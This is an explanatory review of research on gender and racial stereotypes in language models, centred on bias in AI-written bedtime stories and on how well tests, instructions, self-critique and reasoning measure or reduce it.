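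The short test was a poor guide to bias in realistic use. Across three measures and three realistic tasks, the nine rank correlations between the short test and realistic use averaged 0.12, ranging from −0.39 to 0.57. For bedtime stories, the correlations were −0.07 for neutrality, 0.57 for skew and 0.36 for stereotype. When the researchers used the short test to pick the least biased of three sizes of Llama 2, the choice was right in three of nine comparisons, no better than guessing. The realistic tasks didn't predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so bias in stories has to be measured by testing stories.

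This result doesn't rule out a relationship. Only seven models had usable scores on the short test, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The correlation of 0.57 for skew in bedtime stories could reflect a moderate link that the study was too small to confirm. The models are also old, mostly Llama 2 and Google's Flan-PaLM. But anyone who relies on a short test needs positive evidence that it works, and Lum and colleagues looked for it and didn't find it.

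The short test may fail for several reasons. The fragment "accountant is" gives the model almost no context, and a male or female word is an unlikely continuation, so the test compares two small probabilities and ignores the words the model would normally produce. When the model writes a story, it follows an instruction like those it saw in post-training, and it usually sets the character's gender by choosing a name or pronoun in the middle of a full sentence. The short test is also more sensitive to wording. When Lum and colleagues tried ten wordings of each prompt on the Llama 2 models, the scores varied much more for the fragments than within any of the realistic tasks.

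Even a short test that perfectly predicted the bedtime-story results would measure only part of the bias, because those results record the future accountant's gender but not whether the character is brave, whether anyone mentions their hair, or who solves the story's problem.

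## Why is implicit bias harder to remove than explicit bias?

Post-training has taught language models to reject openly sexist statements but has done much less to remove the associations behind them. Researchers have shown this gap in several ways, though some of their tests exaggerate it. The reasons for the gap are less certain. Part of the reason is that a rater who reads one story can't see a bias that appears only across hundreds. Safeguards may also fail to act unless something in the request marks it as sensitive. And each choice that contributes to the bias is reasonable in a story, so it is hard to write a rule against it.

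### Julia, Ben and a list of words

The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024; published in PNAS in 2025). They first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests, and it did well on all of them. One test asks questions about a text that doesn't give enough information to answer them, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough to keep their job. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it couldn't tell. It also wrote about different social groups with similar sentiment and treated them almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

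Then they gave it a word association test. The prompt contains a list of words in random order and tells the model to write one of two names after each word. To test for gender bias about careers, the names might be Julia and Ben. Half the words would be about family ("wedding", "children") and half about careers ("office", "salary"). The score is

score = (share of family words given to Julia) + (share of career words given to Ben) − 1

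If Julia gets all seven family words and Ben gets all seven career words, the score is 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 1, the maximum. If Julia gets three of the family words and Ben gets six of the career words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A complete reversal of the stereotype scores −1. A model that writes "Ben" after every word scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so a general preference for one name doesn't count as bias. The researchers varied the names, the word order and the wording of the instructions, and averaged the scores.

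In one typical reply about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five of the seven humanities to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy", which is a score of 0.43. It assigned the other two sciences, biology and chemistry, to "girl" and the other two humanities, philosophy and history, to "boy".

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 19 of them. Associations were strongest for race and moderate for gender, but all eight models linked boys with science. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

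The researchers also had the models make decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running two workshops, one about weddings and one about management. When asked who should lead each workshop, it tended to give the management one to Ben, even though it overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people.

These models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the same test to four models released in late 2024 and 2025. The average scores were 0.41 for GPT-4.1, 0.46 for Llama 3.3, 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.1. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered the scores in some model families. The averages cover 15 stereotypes, three of them about gender. Apsel and Jones chose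 these 15 because they had produced consistent bias in the original study, so the averages do not represent stereotypes in general.

### The same claim, asked indirectly and openly

Bai and colleagues compared a word list with other researchers' benchmarks, which differ from it in many ways. A fairer comparison would test the same model on the same stereotype, both indirectly and openly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with six models in *Explicit vs. Implicit*.

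For the indirect version, the researchers gave a model a sentence such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" and a shuffled list of ten words for the two groups, such as five men's names and five women's. The model had to fill both blanks from the list, and they counted the answer as stereotyped only if both blanks matched the stereotype. For the open version, the researchers filled the blanks with the names of the groups, so that the sentence linked men with careers and women with family. They then asked the model how far it agreed, on a five-point scale, and counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as stereotyped. They call this self-reflection because the model directly judges the kind of claim it has just completed.

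The table gives the share of stereotyped answers about gender, with the indirect version first and the open version second.

| Model | Career and family | Occupations | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.94 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.38 | 0.70 / 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.89 / 0.21 | 0.95 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.78 / 0.38 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 / 0.14 | 0.97 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.01 |
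| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.20 | 0.43 / 0.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.01 |

The first number is higher in every cell, but the two scales have different neutral points. A model can score 0 on the open version by disagreeing every time. On the indirect version it has to put somebody in each blank, and if it picked one man and one woman and placed them at random, it would match the stereotype half the time. Against that baseline of 0.5, Llama 2's 0.48 for careers is no evidence of bias, but Gemini's 0.94 and 1.00 are evidence of strong bias. The gap between the two versions is therefore large for careers and occupations in the newer models, and fairly modest for science.

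Some of the open answers are also hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with more than half of the statements about occupations. Zhao and colleagues took the occupations from US labour statistics, pairing mostly male jobs with mostly female ones, so agreement may have been a factual answer about the workforce.

Zhao and colleagues then examined how model size, training data and post-training affect the two kinds of bias. Llama models that had not been post-trained showed less explicit bias and more implicit bias as their parameters and training data increased. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.03 on the explicit test and about 0.72 on the implicit one. The researchers also post-trained two small Llama models on human preferences for harmless answers, testing them every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, but implicit bias stayed within a fixed range.

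This last experiment is the most direct evidence that ordinary post-training removes one kind of bias and leaves the other. However, one result does not fit this pattern well. On the open questions, the 405-billion-parameter model averaged 0.21 across all six stereotypes in the study with post-training, well above the 0.03 without it. This may be because models without post-training are bad at answering rating questions, and anything short of agreement counts as unbiased.

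Explicit bias hasn't disappeared from newer models either. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on nine kinds of bias, from gender to caste. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety tools. When a prompt asked outright which of two people should get some authority or resource, the models refused 16.1% of the time, and when they answered, they chose the stereotyped option 98% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini refused more often than average (22.9%), but every answer it gave was stereotyped. In this task, the protection against explicit bias consisted of refusing to answer, which is useless for fiction because a model can't sensibly refuse to write a bedtime story.

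### What do association tests measure?

Psychologists have long disagreed about what the Implicit Association Test measures in people. Apsel and Jones describe the traditional view that it detects personal attitudes people are unable or unwilling to report. They also describe a view that has gained ground over the past decade, that the test measures associations people learn from what tends to occur together around them, whatever they believe. Researchers also dispute how well a person's score predicts behaviour.

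The second view suits language models better, since they learn from which words occur together in text. Much simpler programs that represent a word only by the words usually found near it also reproduce associations like those in human test results, so no hidden attitude is needed to explain them. Bai and colleagues don't claim to have found one, and they warn against comparing a model's score with a person's, because the human test measures reaction times and theirs records which words the model chooses.

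A stronger objection to the word "implicit" is that the prompt forces a choice. The model must assign "wedding" and "office" to Julia or Ben, with no option to say that neither name fits. A person given the same task might follow the stereotype because it is the only pattern available. A high score therefore shows that a model has learned the stereotype and uses it when it has no other basis for choosing. That is a weaker finding than hidden prejudice, but it is still relevant to stories, because a request for a bedtime story also leaves the model to fill in most details, such as which child gets the map.

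Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, built a test closer to the human one, in which each question has a right answer. The test gives the model a word such as "office" and two pairings to choose from, for example "male + career" and "female + family". The right answer is the pairing that contains "career", whichever gender comes with it. In half of the trials the pairings follow the stereotype, and in the other half the genders are switched. Bias appears as lower accuracy in the switched trials.

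On career and family words, the drop was 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 (95% interval 2.6 to 17.3), 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Refusals could have distorted the results, but Cohen and Kincaid found that the models gave a valid answer more than 98% of the time. They conclude that not all language models have such associations. That is fair for this test, but GPT-5's result shows only that it can ignore gender when the task has a correct answer, not which name it would write after "office" if either were allowed.

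Researchers also dispute whether any of these tests predicts what a model does elsewhere. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) separate two distinctions that are easily confused. Implicit and explicit bias differ in how openly the bias is expressed, whereas intrinsic bias is found in a model's internal representations and extrinsic bias in its output. They note that measures of intrinsic bias often fail to match measures of extrinsic bias.

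Bai and colleagues report that their test, which uses only the model's answers, predicts decisions better than a measure based on numerical representations of the words. A one-point rise in the test score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt for this comparison, with the word list first, so it may simply have stayed consistent with what it had just written.

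This evidence does not show that association scores predict bias in stories, and the short test that Lum and colleagues tried predicted bias in bedtime stories poorly. The association tests are still good evidence that explicit and implicit measures of bias can give different results.

### A rater sees one story at a time

In a common form of post-training, raters compare two answers to the same request, and the model is trained to produce answers like the preferred one more often. A rater can immediately mark down an answer that says girls are too emotional to lead, but will find nothing to mark down in the story about Mira when reading it on its own.

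Showing the rater Tom's story as well would hardly help. The rates in the audit by Muthukumarana and colleagues work out to an average of about 4.8 agency words in a 150-word story for a daughter and 5.2 in one for a son. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, a story will typically be about 2.2 words above or below its average, which is about five times the difference between the two averages.

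No published study appears to have worked out how many stories a rater would need, but a rough estimate is easy to make from these rates. The standard formula for comparing two Poisson averages is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₁)²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two averages and n is the number of stories of each kind. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With unrounded averages of 4.82 and 5.23,

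n = 7.85 × 10.05 / 0.169 ≈ 470.

To detect the bias, a rater would need to count the agency words in about 470 stories for daughters and another 470 for sons. Comparing a single pair would be barely better than a coin toss, because the son's story would have more agency words about 49% of the time and the daughter's about 39%, with a tie in the remaining cases.

The exact number depends on the assumptions. The stories in the audit were a little longer than 150 words, which lowers the estimate to about 375, but real word counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, which raises it. Sociability words differed more between daughters and sons, so about 120 stories of each kind would be enough to detect that difference, though this is still far more than any rater compares at once. The calculation also assumes that readers only count words, and a good reader who follows the plot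 might need fewer stories.

An automated rater that reads answers one at a time has the same difficulty. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers from their tests, it mostly failed to detect the bias.

Post-training can still change a bias that is hard to see, because it adds up a very large number of small judgements. If raters slightly preferred stories with bold heroines, the average heroine could become bolder without any rater noticing a pattern. OpenAI's researchers found that reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, did reduce stereotypes in ChatGPT's stories. But when the bias is hard to see, nobody is deliberately steering the change, so the same process could just as easily strengthen stereotypes if raters happen to find sweet, gentle girls a little more charming.

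### Safeguards that miss the subject

A second explanation is that post-training teaches a model to be careful only about subjects it recognises as sensitive. The best evidence for this concerns race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that "black" and "white" can refer to either race or colour.

One study compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using 9,232 prompts about Black people and stereotypes of negativity, guilt and weapons. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed with an association, such as black being related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to match the words itself. After post-training, agreement with the explicit stereotypes fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, the share of stereotyped matches rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, while an unbiased model would match at random and score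 50%.

Post-training appeared to make the implicit bias worse, but the post-trained model behaved as if "black" and "white" referred to colours. When the researchers said that the words were colours, the share was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the share fell to 38.5%.

To check this inside the model, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. This method copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

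1. They asked the model whether a masked word referred to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer.
2. They ran the model on an association prompt and saved the activation it computed for "black" or "white".
3. They repeated the first question with the saved activation in place of the masked word's own, and recorded how much the two probabilities changed.

The researchers subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color" and averaged the result over the layers. A positive score means that "color" gained more than "race", so the saved activation represented a colour. The post-trained model scored 0.188, almost the same as its score of 0.189 when the words were explicitly labelled as colours in the prompt. It scored −0.345 for names, so it could represent race when the prompt made it obvious. The version without post-training scored −0.022, close to an even balance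 between the two meanings.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether making the model represent race would reduce the bias. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model processed the association prompts. The share of stereotyped responses dropped from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the activations in the early layers worked best, and inserting them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

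Fine-tuning, which changes the model permanently, worked better. The researchers trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race. The stereotyped share fell to 42.4%, slightly past the neutral point. Training only the early layers worked equally well (42.3%), but training only the late layers left the share at 58.7%. Explicit bias fell too. As a side effect, the model sometimes made a positive remark about race without answering the question. This happened in about 17% of cases after training all the layers or only the late ones, but in 3.7% after training only the early ones.

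This remedy is unusual because most attempts to reduce bias try to make a model ignore the group. The interventions are good evidence that representing race reduces this bias in this model. The wider account is less certain because the contrast between explicit and implicit bias came from the 70B model, whereas the work on activations used the 8B one. The 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so its safeguards evidently worked poorly even when race was explicit.

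The implicit answers may also not all be racial. Revolvers are often black, and English has many phrases in which black means something bad. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, a defensible but broad standard. They also had the model give its single most likely answer each time, so a slight lean towards the stereotype would look the same as a strong one.

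### Is it the same for gender?

Sun and colleagues studied only race and left gender to future work. If their explanation also holds for gender, "Julia", "Ben", "girl" and "boy" should trigger the safeguards and lower the implicit bias, as "DeShawn" and "Jake" did, because these words are not ambiguous in the way "black" is.

Models seem to be much more careful with names that suggest race than with names that suggest gender. In word association tests that use gendered names, they show strong bias about careers. Zhao and colleagues also ran a race test of the same design on the same six models. The models scored between 0.27 and 0.46 on race, at or below what random placement would give, and between 0.48 and 0.94 on gender and careers. The refusal rates in Kumar and colleagues' study are consistent with this. When asked to attach a negative description to one of several groups, models refused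 13.6% of the time for race and 3.7% for gender.

Muthukumarana and colleagues examined the activations of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it processed prompts for bedtime stories. At each of the three layers they studied, a simple classifier could tell from the activations whether the child was a daughter or a son with at least 99.75% accuracy. This is unsurprising, since the prompt states the child's gender. But the same model still wrote stereotyped stories, which rules out the simplest version of "blindness" for gender, in which the model doesn't represent the child's gender at all.

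They then swapped the activations, giving the model the "daughter" version while it prepared a story for a son, and vice versa. If that activation controlled the stereotype, the swap should have moved the story towards the other gender's pattern. As a control, they made random changes of the same size. The swap's effect did not reliably differ from that of the random change in any of 12 comparisons. However, they replaced only the activation at the last word of the prompt, so the model could still read "daughter" or "son" from the earlier words. The experiment therefore shows only that gender information isn't all in one place, not that it is irrelevant. This is consistent with other researchers' difficulties in removing it.

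*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on more than 800 pictures of people at work whose gender was impossible to tell. When asked to describe the pictures, three of the models almost always wrote "the person". When forced to choose between male and female, all four usually said male, even for jobs that women mostly do. They called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

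A neutral answer to an open question can hide a strong default, which supports the general idea that safeguards cover only some kinds of request. But the details don't match the account for race. For several occupations, such as florist, activations in the middle of the network leaned female, but this lean faded or disappeared by the final layers. One model wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, then guessed male. It had represented gender and mentioned the stereotype, but its answer was still biased.

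Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined one of the models before post-training and found the same pattern in a milder form. Post-training had strengthened the male default but hadn't created it. Their result may not carry over to stories, because when they gave the model the name of a mostly female occupation without a picture, the female lean grew stronger in the late layers.

These findings suggest that a model must do more than notice gender. It must also treat the request as one where stereotypes are a risk, but "a bedtime story for my daughter" looks nothing like a bias test. Apsel and Jones's results are compatible with this, since reasoning greatly reduced bias for the well-known stereotype about careers but hardly reduced it for ambiguous words such as "dark" and "light". However, no study appears to have repeated the full experiment on gender by making a model more aware of the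 child's gender and then checking its stories. Greater awareness could even increase bias, for example by leading the model to add more flowers to a story for a girl.

### Every choice is a reasonable one

Even if a model could detect the risk of implicit bias, there would be little for a rule to forbid. A rule against saying that women are weak is easy to state and follow, but a rule that girls in stories must not cry would be absurd and would also treat girls and boys differently. Comforting a fox cub and waving goodbye are likewise ordinary things for a character to do, so it would make no sense to ban them.

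Most of the stereotypes in stories are also flattering, while safeguards are mainly designed to prevent insults. Kumar and colleagues asked models to choose which group fitted a description. For gender, the models refused 3.7% of the negative descriptions but only 0.3% of the positive ones. When they did answer, their choices were almost always stereotyped for both negative and positive descriptions, averaged over all the kinds of bias. Kumar and colleagues argue that post-training penalises open harm but not favourable stereotypes. Psychologists have found that people, too, often don't recognise a remark such as "women are naturally nurturing" as prejudice. A story in which everyone loves a kind and gentle girl would go unnoticed for the same reason.

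Occupations raise the same problem, though they might seem easier to regulate. A bedtime story about a girl who grows up to be a nurse is realistic, since women are about 87% of American nurses, and a girl who wants to be a nurse might like to hear it. The model has a problem only if it makes the nurse a girl every time, and a reader can't tell that from a single story.

Deleting the stereotypes from the model altogether wouldn't be sensible either. Bai and colleagues say they don't necessarily want a model with no implicit bias by their measure, because it might be unable to detect stereotypes. A writer needs to know what people expect of girls to write a good story about a girl who defies those expectations.

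Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that when a request says nothing about a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities and roles in the stories. This standard does not judge individual choices, so a story can still include a girl who cries or a boy who draws maps, and a parent can ask for either. But applying it requires comparing many stories, and a model writing for one daughter has no stories written for sons to compare hers with.

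## Do instructions, self-revision or reasoning make stories less biased?

Anyone can add "avoid gender stereotypes" to a request for a story without changing the model. Researchers have tested such instructions, and have also had models explain their own bias, criticise and rewrite their stories, or reason before answering. These methods work best when the bias is visible within a single reply. For example, a model can check that half of the characters are women when it writes 24 stories at once, but it has to guess what to change when it is told to write one fair bedtime story.

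### Early work on self-correction

The idea that a model could correct its own bias is older than ChatGPT. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, had models such as GPT-2 calculate the probabilities for each next word twice, once from the text so far (x) and once with an added line announcing, for example, that the text was sexist. For each possible word w they computed

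Δ(w) = P(w | x) − P(w | announcement, x)

Schick and colleagues' method lowers a word's probability if Δ is negative, which means the announcement makes the word more likely. This suits words typical of openly sexist text, but "kind" and "garden" are probably not among them. Schick and colleagues said they had not eliminated the problem.

Two years later, larger models could follow a plain instruction to avoid bias. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, asked models for unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions and had them first write out how to avoid stereotypes. This cut the largest model's bias score by 84%. Instructions also changed its pronoun choices. With no instruction, its use of "her" for an occupation correlated at about 0.5 with the real share of women in that job. The correlation fell to about 0 when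 they asked it to avoid stereotypes, and rose to nearly 1 when they gave it the real percentages to match. In a test on law course admissions, the same approach overcorrected, turning a 3% disadvantage for Black students into a 7% advantage.

*Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) tried two methods on multiple-choice questions. The model either explained which answers rest on invalid assumptions before choosing, or answered and was then asked to answer again without bias. Researchers disagree about how well models can correct themselves. Ganguli and colleagues found the ability only in models with at least 22 billion parameters, a threshold that *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models lack moral sensitivity and use outside feedback poorly.

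### A one-sentence instruction

Agency is a matter of degree, unlike a multiple-choice answer, which is either stereotyped or not. The most relevant test of a fairness instruction on agency used biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters instead of stories. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) had three models write these texts about people of different genders and races, then repeated the requests with an extra sentence telling the model to show no bias in "language agency across gender or race".

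To score the results, they trained a classifier to label each sentence as agentic or communal. It labelled 92% of test sentences correctly, compared with 47% for matching words against a list, another sign that word counts are a poor guide to agency. For each group of people, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. Their bias score is the variance of this difference across groups, so it is zero if the difference is the same for every group. The table gives the scores for gender alone, before and after they added the instruction.

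| Text | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 38.1 → 29.6 | 60.3 → 19.0 | 37.1 → 34.7 |
| Professor reviews | 22.3 → 15.5 | 36.6 → 122.5 | 68.3 → 10.8 |
| Reference letters | 43.6 → 3.2 | 59.1 → 69.9 | 44.9 → 23.7 |

For gender alone, the instruction lowered the bias score in seven of the nine cases, though by unpredictable amounts. The score rose in the other two, both with Mistral. Wan and Chang's conclusion that such instructions often make bias worse holds for their overall score, which also covers race and combinations of race and gender, and which rose in five of the nine cases.

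A variance also doesn't show the direction of the bias. In GPT-3.5's reviews of white professors, men led by 5.6 points in agency without the instruction, and women led by 16.8 points with it. In Mistral's reviews of Asian professors, the men's lead grew from 8.0 to 23.0 points. Wan and Chang suspect that the models don't understand what fairness in agency would mean. Even a model that understood this would have trouble following the instruction, because each review describes only one person.

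The models in this study are old and two of them are small, so the exact numbers are out of date. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) tried something similar with somewhat newer models, and the results were also disappointing. GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model chose references for a paper, and the prompt included an instruction not to prefer male authors or guess gender from names. The instruction reduced gender bias only modestly. When women had written most of the candidate papers, it made the models favour that majority more.

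### Giving a model its own explanation

An instruction may work better if it tells the model what went wrong last time. This is the idea behind BAME, short for Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanation, which Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, tested on stories about people at work. They used 25 occupational groups, three models and three prompts, with 24 stories for each combination:

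25 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 5,400 stories.

The model wrote all 24 stories in one reply, so each was one to three sentences long. When the researchers asked for a single story, it was often more than 800 words long.

The plain prompt asked for 24 stories about meeting 24 professionals in a given field, each with a gender and an ethnicity. Another prompt added that the stories should have an "equal and balanced proportion" of both. The researchers chose these words because GPT-4 had given several different meanings for "fair" and "unbiased". BAME took three steps:

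1. The researchers counted the genders and ethnicities in the stories from the plain prompt.
2. They showed the model these counts and asked it to explain them, adding that they did not mean this as criticism.
3. They asked for 24 new stories with a balanced cast and told the model to take its own explanation into account.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote that many cultures have traditionally treated cooking and serving as women's work, and that this stereotype might have influenced its food service characters.

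The table shows the percentage of occupations that came out exactly equal, with 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Plain prompt | Request for balance | BAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

BAME did best for Claude, but the simple request for balance did better for Llama. For GPT-4 Turbo, BAME was worse than no remedy. It left 68% of occupations with more women than men and none with more men. The simple request left 52% with more women.

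There was little imbalance to remove, since women were already 51.5% of the characters in each model's stories with the plain prompt. Exact equality is also a strict standard, because 13 women and 11 men counts as a failure. Choosing each character's gender by coin toss would give exactly 12 of each only about 16% of the time. With the plain prompt, all three models produced an equal split at least twice as often as that, so they were probably already balancing the cast without being instructed to.

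The results also rest on a single batch of stories for each occupation and prompt. Claude's rise from 64% to 84% (16 occupations to 21) and Llama's fall from 84% to 68% (21 to 17) are small enough that they could be chance. The rises from 11 occupations to 21 for Claude, and from 8 to 21 for Llama with the simple request, are probably too large to be chance. The study is therefore good evidence that asking for balance works in some models, but weak evidence that the explanation adds anything for gender.

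Dimgba and colleagues found stronger results for combinations of gender and ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. They divided each group's share of the characters by its target share, so a score of 1 is perfect. In Claude's stories, group averages ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 with the simple request and from 0.7 to 1.3 with BAME. The improvement was statistically significant in all three models. But the final BAME prompt also asked for a balance of women and men within each ethnicity, which the simple request did not. That addition could account for the improvement even if the explanations had no effect.

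Some of the explanations were not very useful. GPT-4 Turbo's explanation for its food service characters was a deliberate effort to be diverse, and its response about personal care was that it couldn't see the stories. Neither identifies a bias to correct, which may be why BAME helped this model so little. Dimgba and colleagues treat the explanations as text that reveals recurring associations, not as evidence of what happened inside the model.

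The study mainly measured who appears in the stories. The researchers also compared how characters were described, and found that Claude's stories about Asian and Pacific Islander characters shifted from words such as "patient" and "explained" to words such as "led" and "optimized". They didn't make the same comparison between women and men. One of Llama's BAME stories introduces a chef called Jamal as a warm and energetic African American woman with a contagious smile. She helps balance the cast, but her description is as communal as anything in the story about Mira.

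### Criticising and rewriting a story

A model can revise a biased text only if it, or another model, recognises the bias. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, gave ChatGPT a word association test with the names Sara and John. It assigned all seven family words to Sara and all seven career words to John. When Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?", ChatGPT replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. More than ten repetitions gave similar results.

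This is more encouraging than Bai and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 mostly failed to detect bias in its own answers. However, Hills didn't test whether a revised list would be fairer, or whether the model would also report bias in an unbiased list. The stereotype was also obvious in the list, and a model asked the same question about Mira's story would have much less to find.

Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, tested an instruction and a cycle of criticism and rewriting on stories of about 500 words. Each of their 1,440 prompts combined a picture with a description of a man and a woman who were, for example, a couple, teammates, or a career consultant and a client. Six models that accept text and images wrote a short profile of each character and then a story about them.

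The instruction was much more specific than Wan and Chang's. It told the model to have both characters start actions, make decisions and affect the outcome, and to give both varied emotions, strengths and weaknesses. It also told the model not to assign roles by gender, use unnecessary gendered descriptions or mirror the characters artificially.

In the other method, a separate model read the finished story and answered four yes-or-no questions:

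- Do both characters start actions that matter?
- Do they get roughly equal attention?
- Do both have varied emotions?
- Do both show strengths and weaknesses?

If any answer was no, this critic suggested a small edit and the original model rewrote the story. They repeated this up to three times.

The model can compare the man and the woman in the story directly, which it can't do with a single bedtime story, so the task should be easier. Xu and Wang report that both methods improved the profiles and the framing of the stories, but that agency and emotional expression were harder to change. The table gives the average size of the gap between men and women across the six models, ignoring its direction.

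| Gap between men and women | No remedy | Instruction | Criticism and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth in the profile (percentage points) | 6.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Higher status (percentage points) | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Main character (correlation with gender) | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Subject of a sentence (times per story) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Positive sentences (percentage points) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

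Most of these changes are small. Both methods left about 85% of the gap in warmth, and up to three rounds of rewriting helped hardly more than the single instruction. The average gap in sentence subjects fell only because Gemini 2.0 Flash improved a lot. With the instruction, that gap grew in four of the six models. After criticism and rewriting, the gap in emotional words also grew in four models.

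The largest improvement was in status, and most of it came from reducing an advantage for women. An AI judge decided which character had the higher status. Where it saw a difference in GPT-4o's original stories, it ranked the woman higher about 56.5% of the time. The instruction lowered this to about 53.6%. But a different judge ranked the woman higher nearly 63% of the time in the original stories, so changing the judge shifted the result more than adding the instruction did.

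The gap in agency may have persisted partly because of how the critic and the researchers assessed it. A story passes the critic's question about action if each character does one thing that matters, even if the man does five more. The researchers measured agency by counting how often each character is the subject of a sentence, a crude proxy that turned out to be unreliable. When they swapped the male and female names and pronouns in finished stories and counted again, the average gap fell from 0.13 to almost zero, although the characters' actions had not changed.

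Correcting stories one at a time also has a more basic problem. Xu and Wang had some of the models write about two women or two men, and the judges identified one main character in about 68% of those stories, a similar share to stories about a man and a woman. Stories usually have a lead character, so a critic that checks for equal attention will flag most of them. Its corrections could make every story more even and still leave the woman as the warm character each time.

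### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. Apsel and Jones tested whether this reasoning reduces implicit bias by running the word association test 50 times for each of their 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

Reasoning lowered the average score from 0.589 to 0.181 for Claude Opus 4.1 and from 0.413 to 0.130 for OpenAI's models. It made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.519 to 0.491) or Llama 3.3 (0.462 to 0.461). The result for Claude is the most convincing, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare GPT-4.1 without reasoning to o3 with it, and the two models may differ in other ways. Llama has no reasoning setting, so they asked it to think step by step instead.

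A second experiment helps explain the reduction. It tested words that have a neutral meaning but usually appear alongside positive or negative ones. People cause damage and restore peace, for example, so "cause" has a negative association and "restore" a positive one. The models showed these associations too, but reasoning did not significantly reduce them in any model. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it instead draws on values about social groups that the model learned in training.

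If they are right, reasoning should help less with a bedtime story, which doesn't look like a test of stereotypes. In the word association test, the model can also see the whole pattern of its answers and even it out by giving the woman's name half of the career words. Apsel and Jones warn that reasoning models may only score better on this task and still show bias elsewhere. They also cite research in which reasoning increased bias on some explicit tests.

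There is little evidence from stories on whether reasoning reduces bias. Dimgba and colleagues briefly tested two models that they classed as reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Qwen2.5-Max, on two occupational groups. o4-mini wrote a superficial plan, while Qwen2.5-Max set out a detailed method for creating a diverse cast. Yet their stories about architects and engineers had the same ethnic mix, with 42% Asian and Pacific Islander characters against a target of 25%. The more careful plan didn't guarantee a more balanced cast, but a few dozen very short stories are weak evidence, and the researchers reported only ethnicity, not gender.

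The DeepSeek-R1 models that Masoudian and colleagues tested also reason before they answer, and the larger ones still linked traits with gender in their stories. Reasoning may have weakened the link without removing it, but the study did not test the same models with reasoning switched off for comparison.

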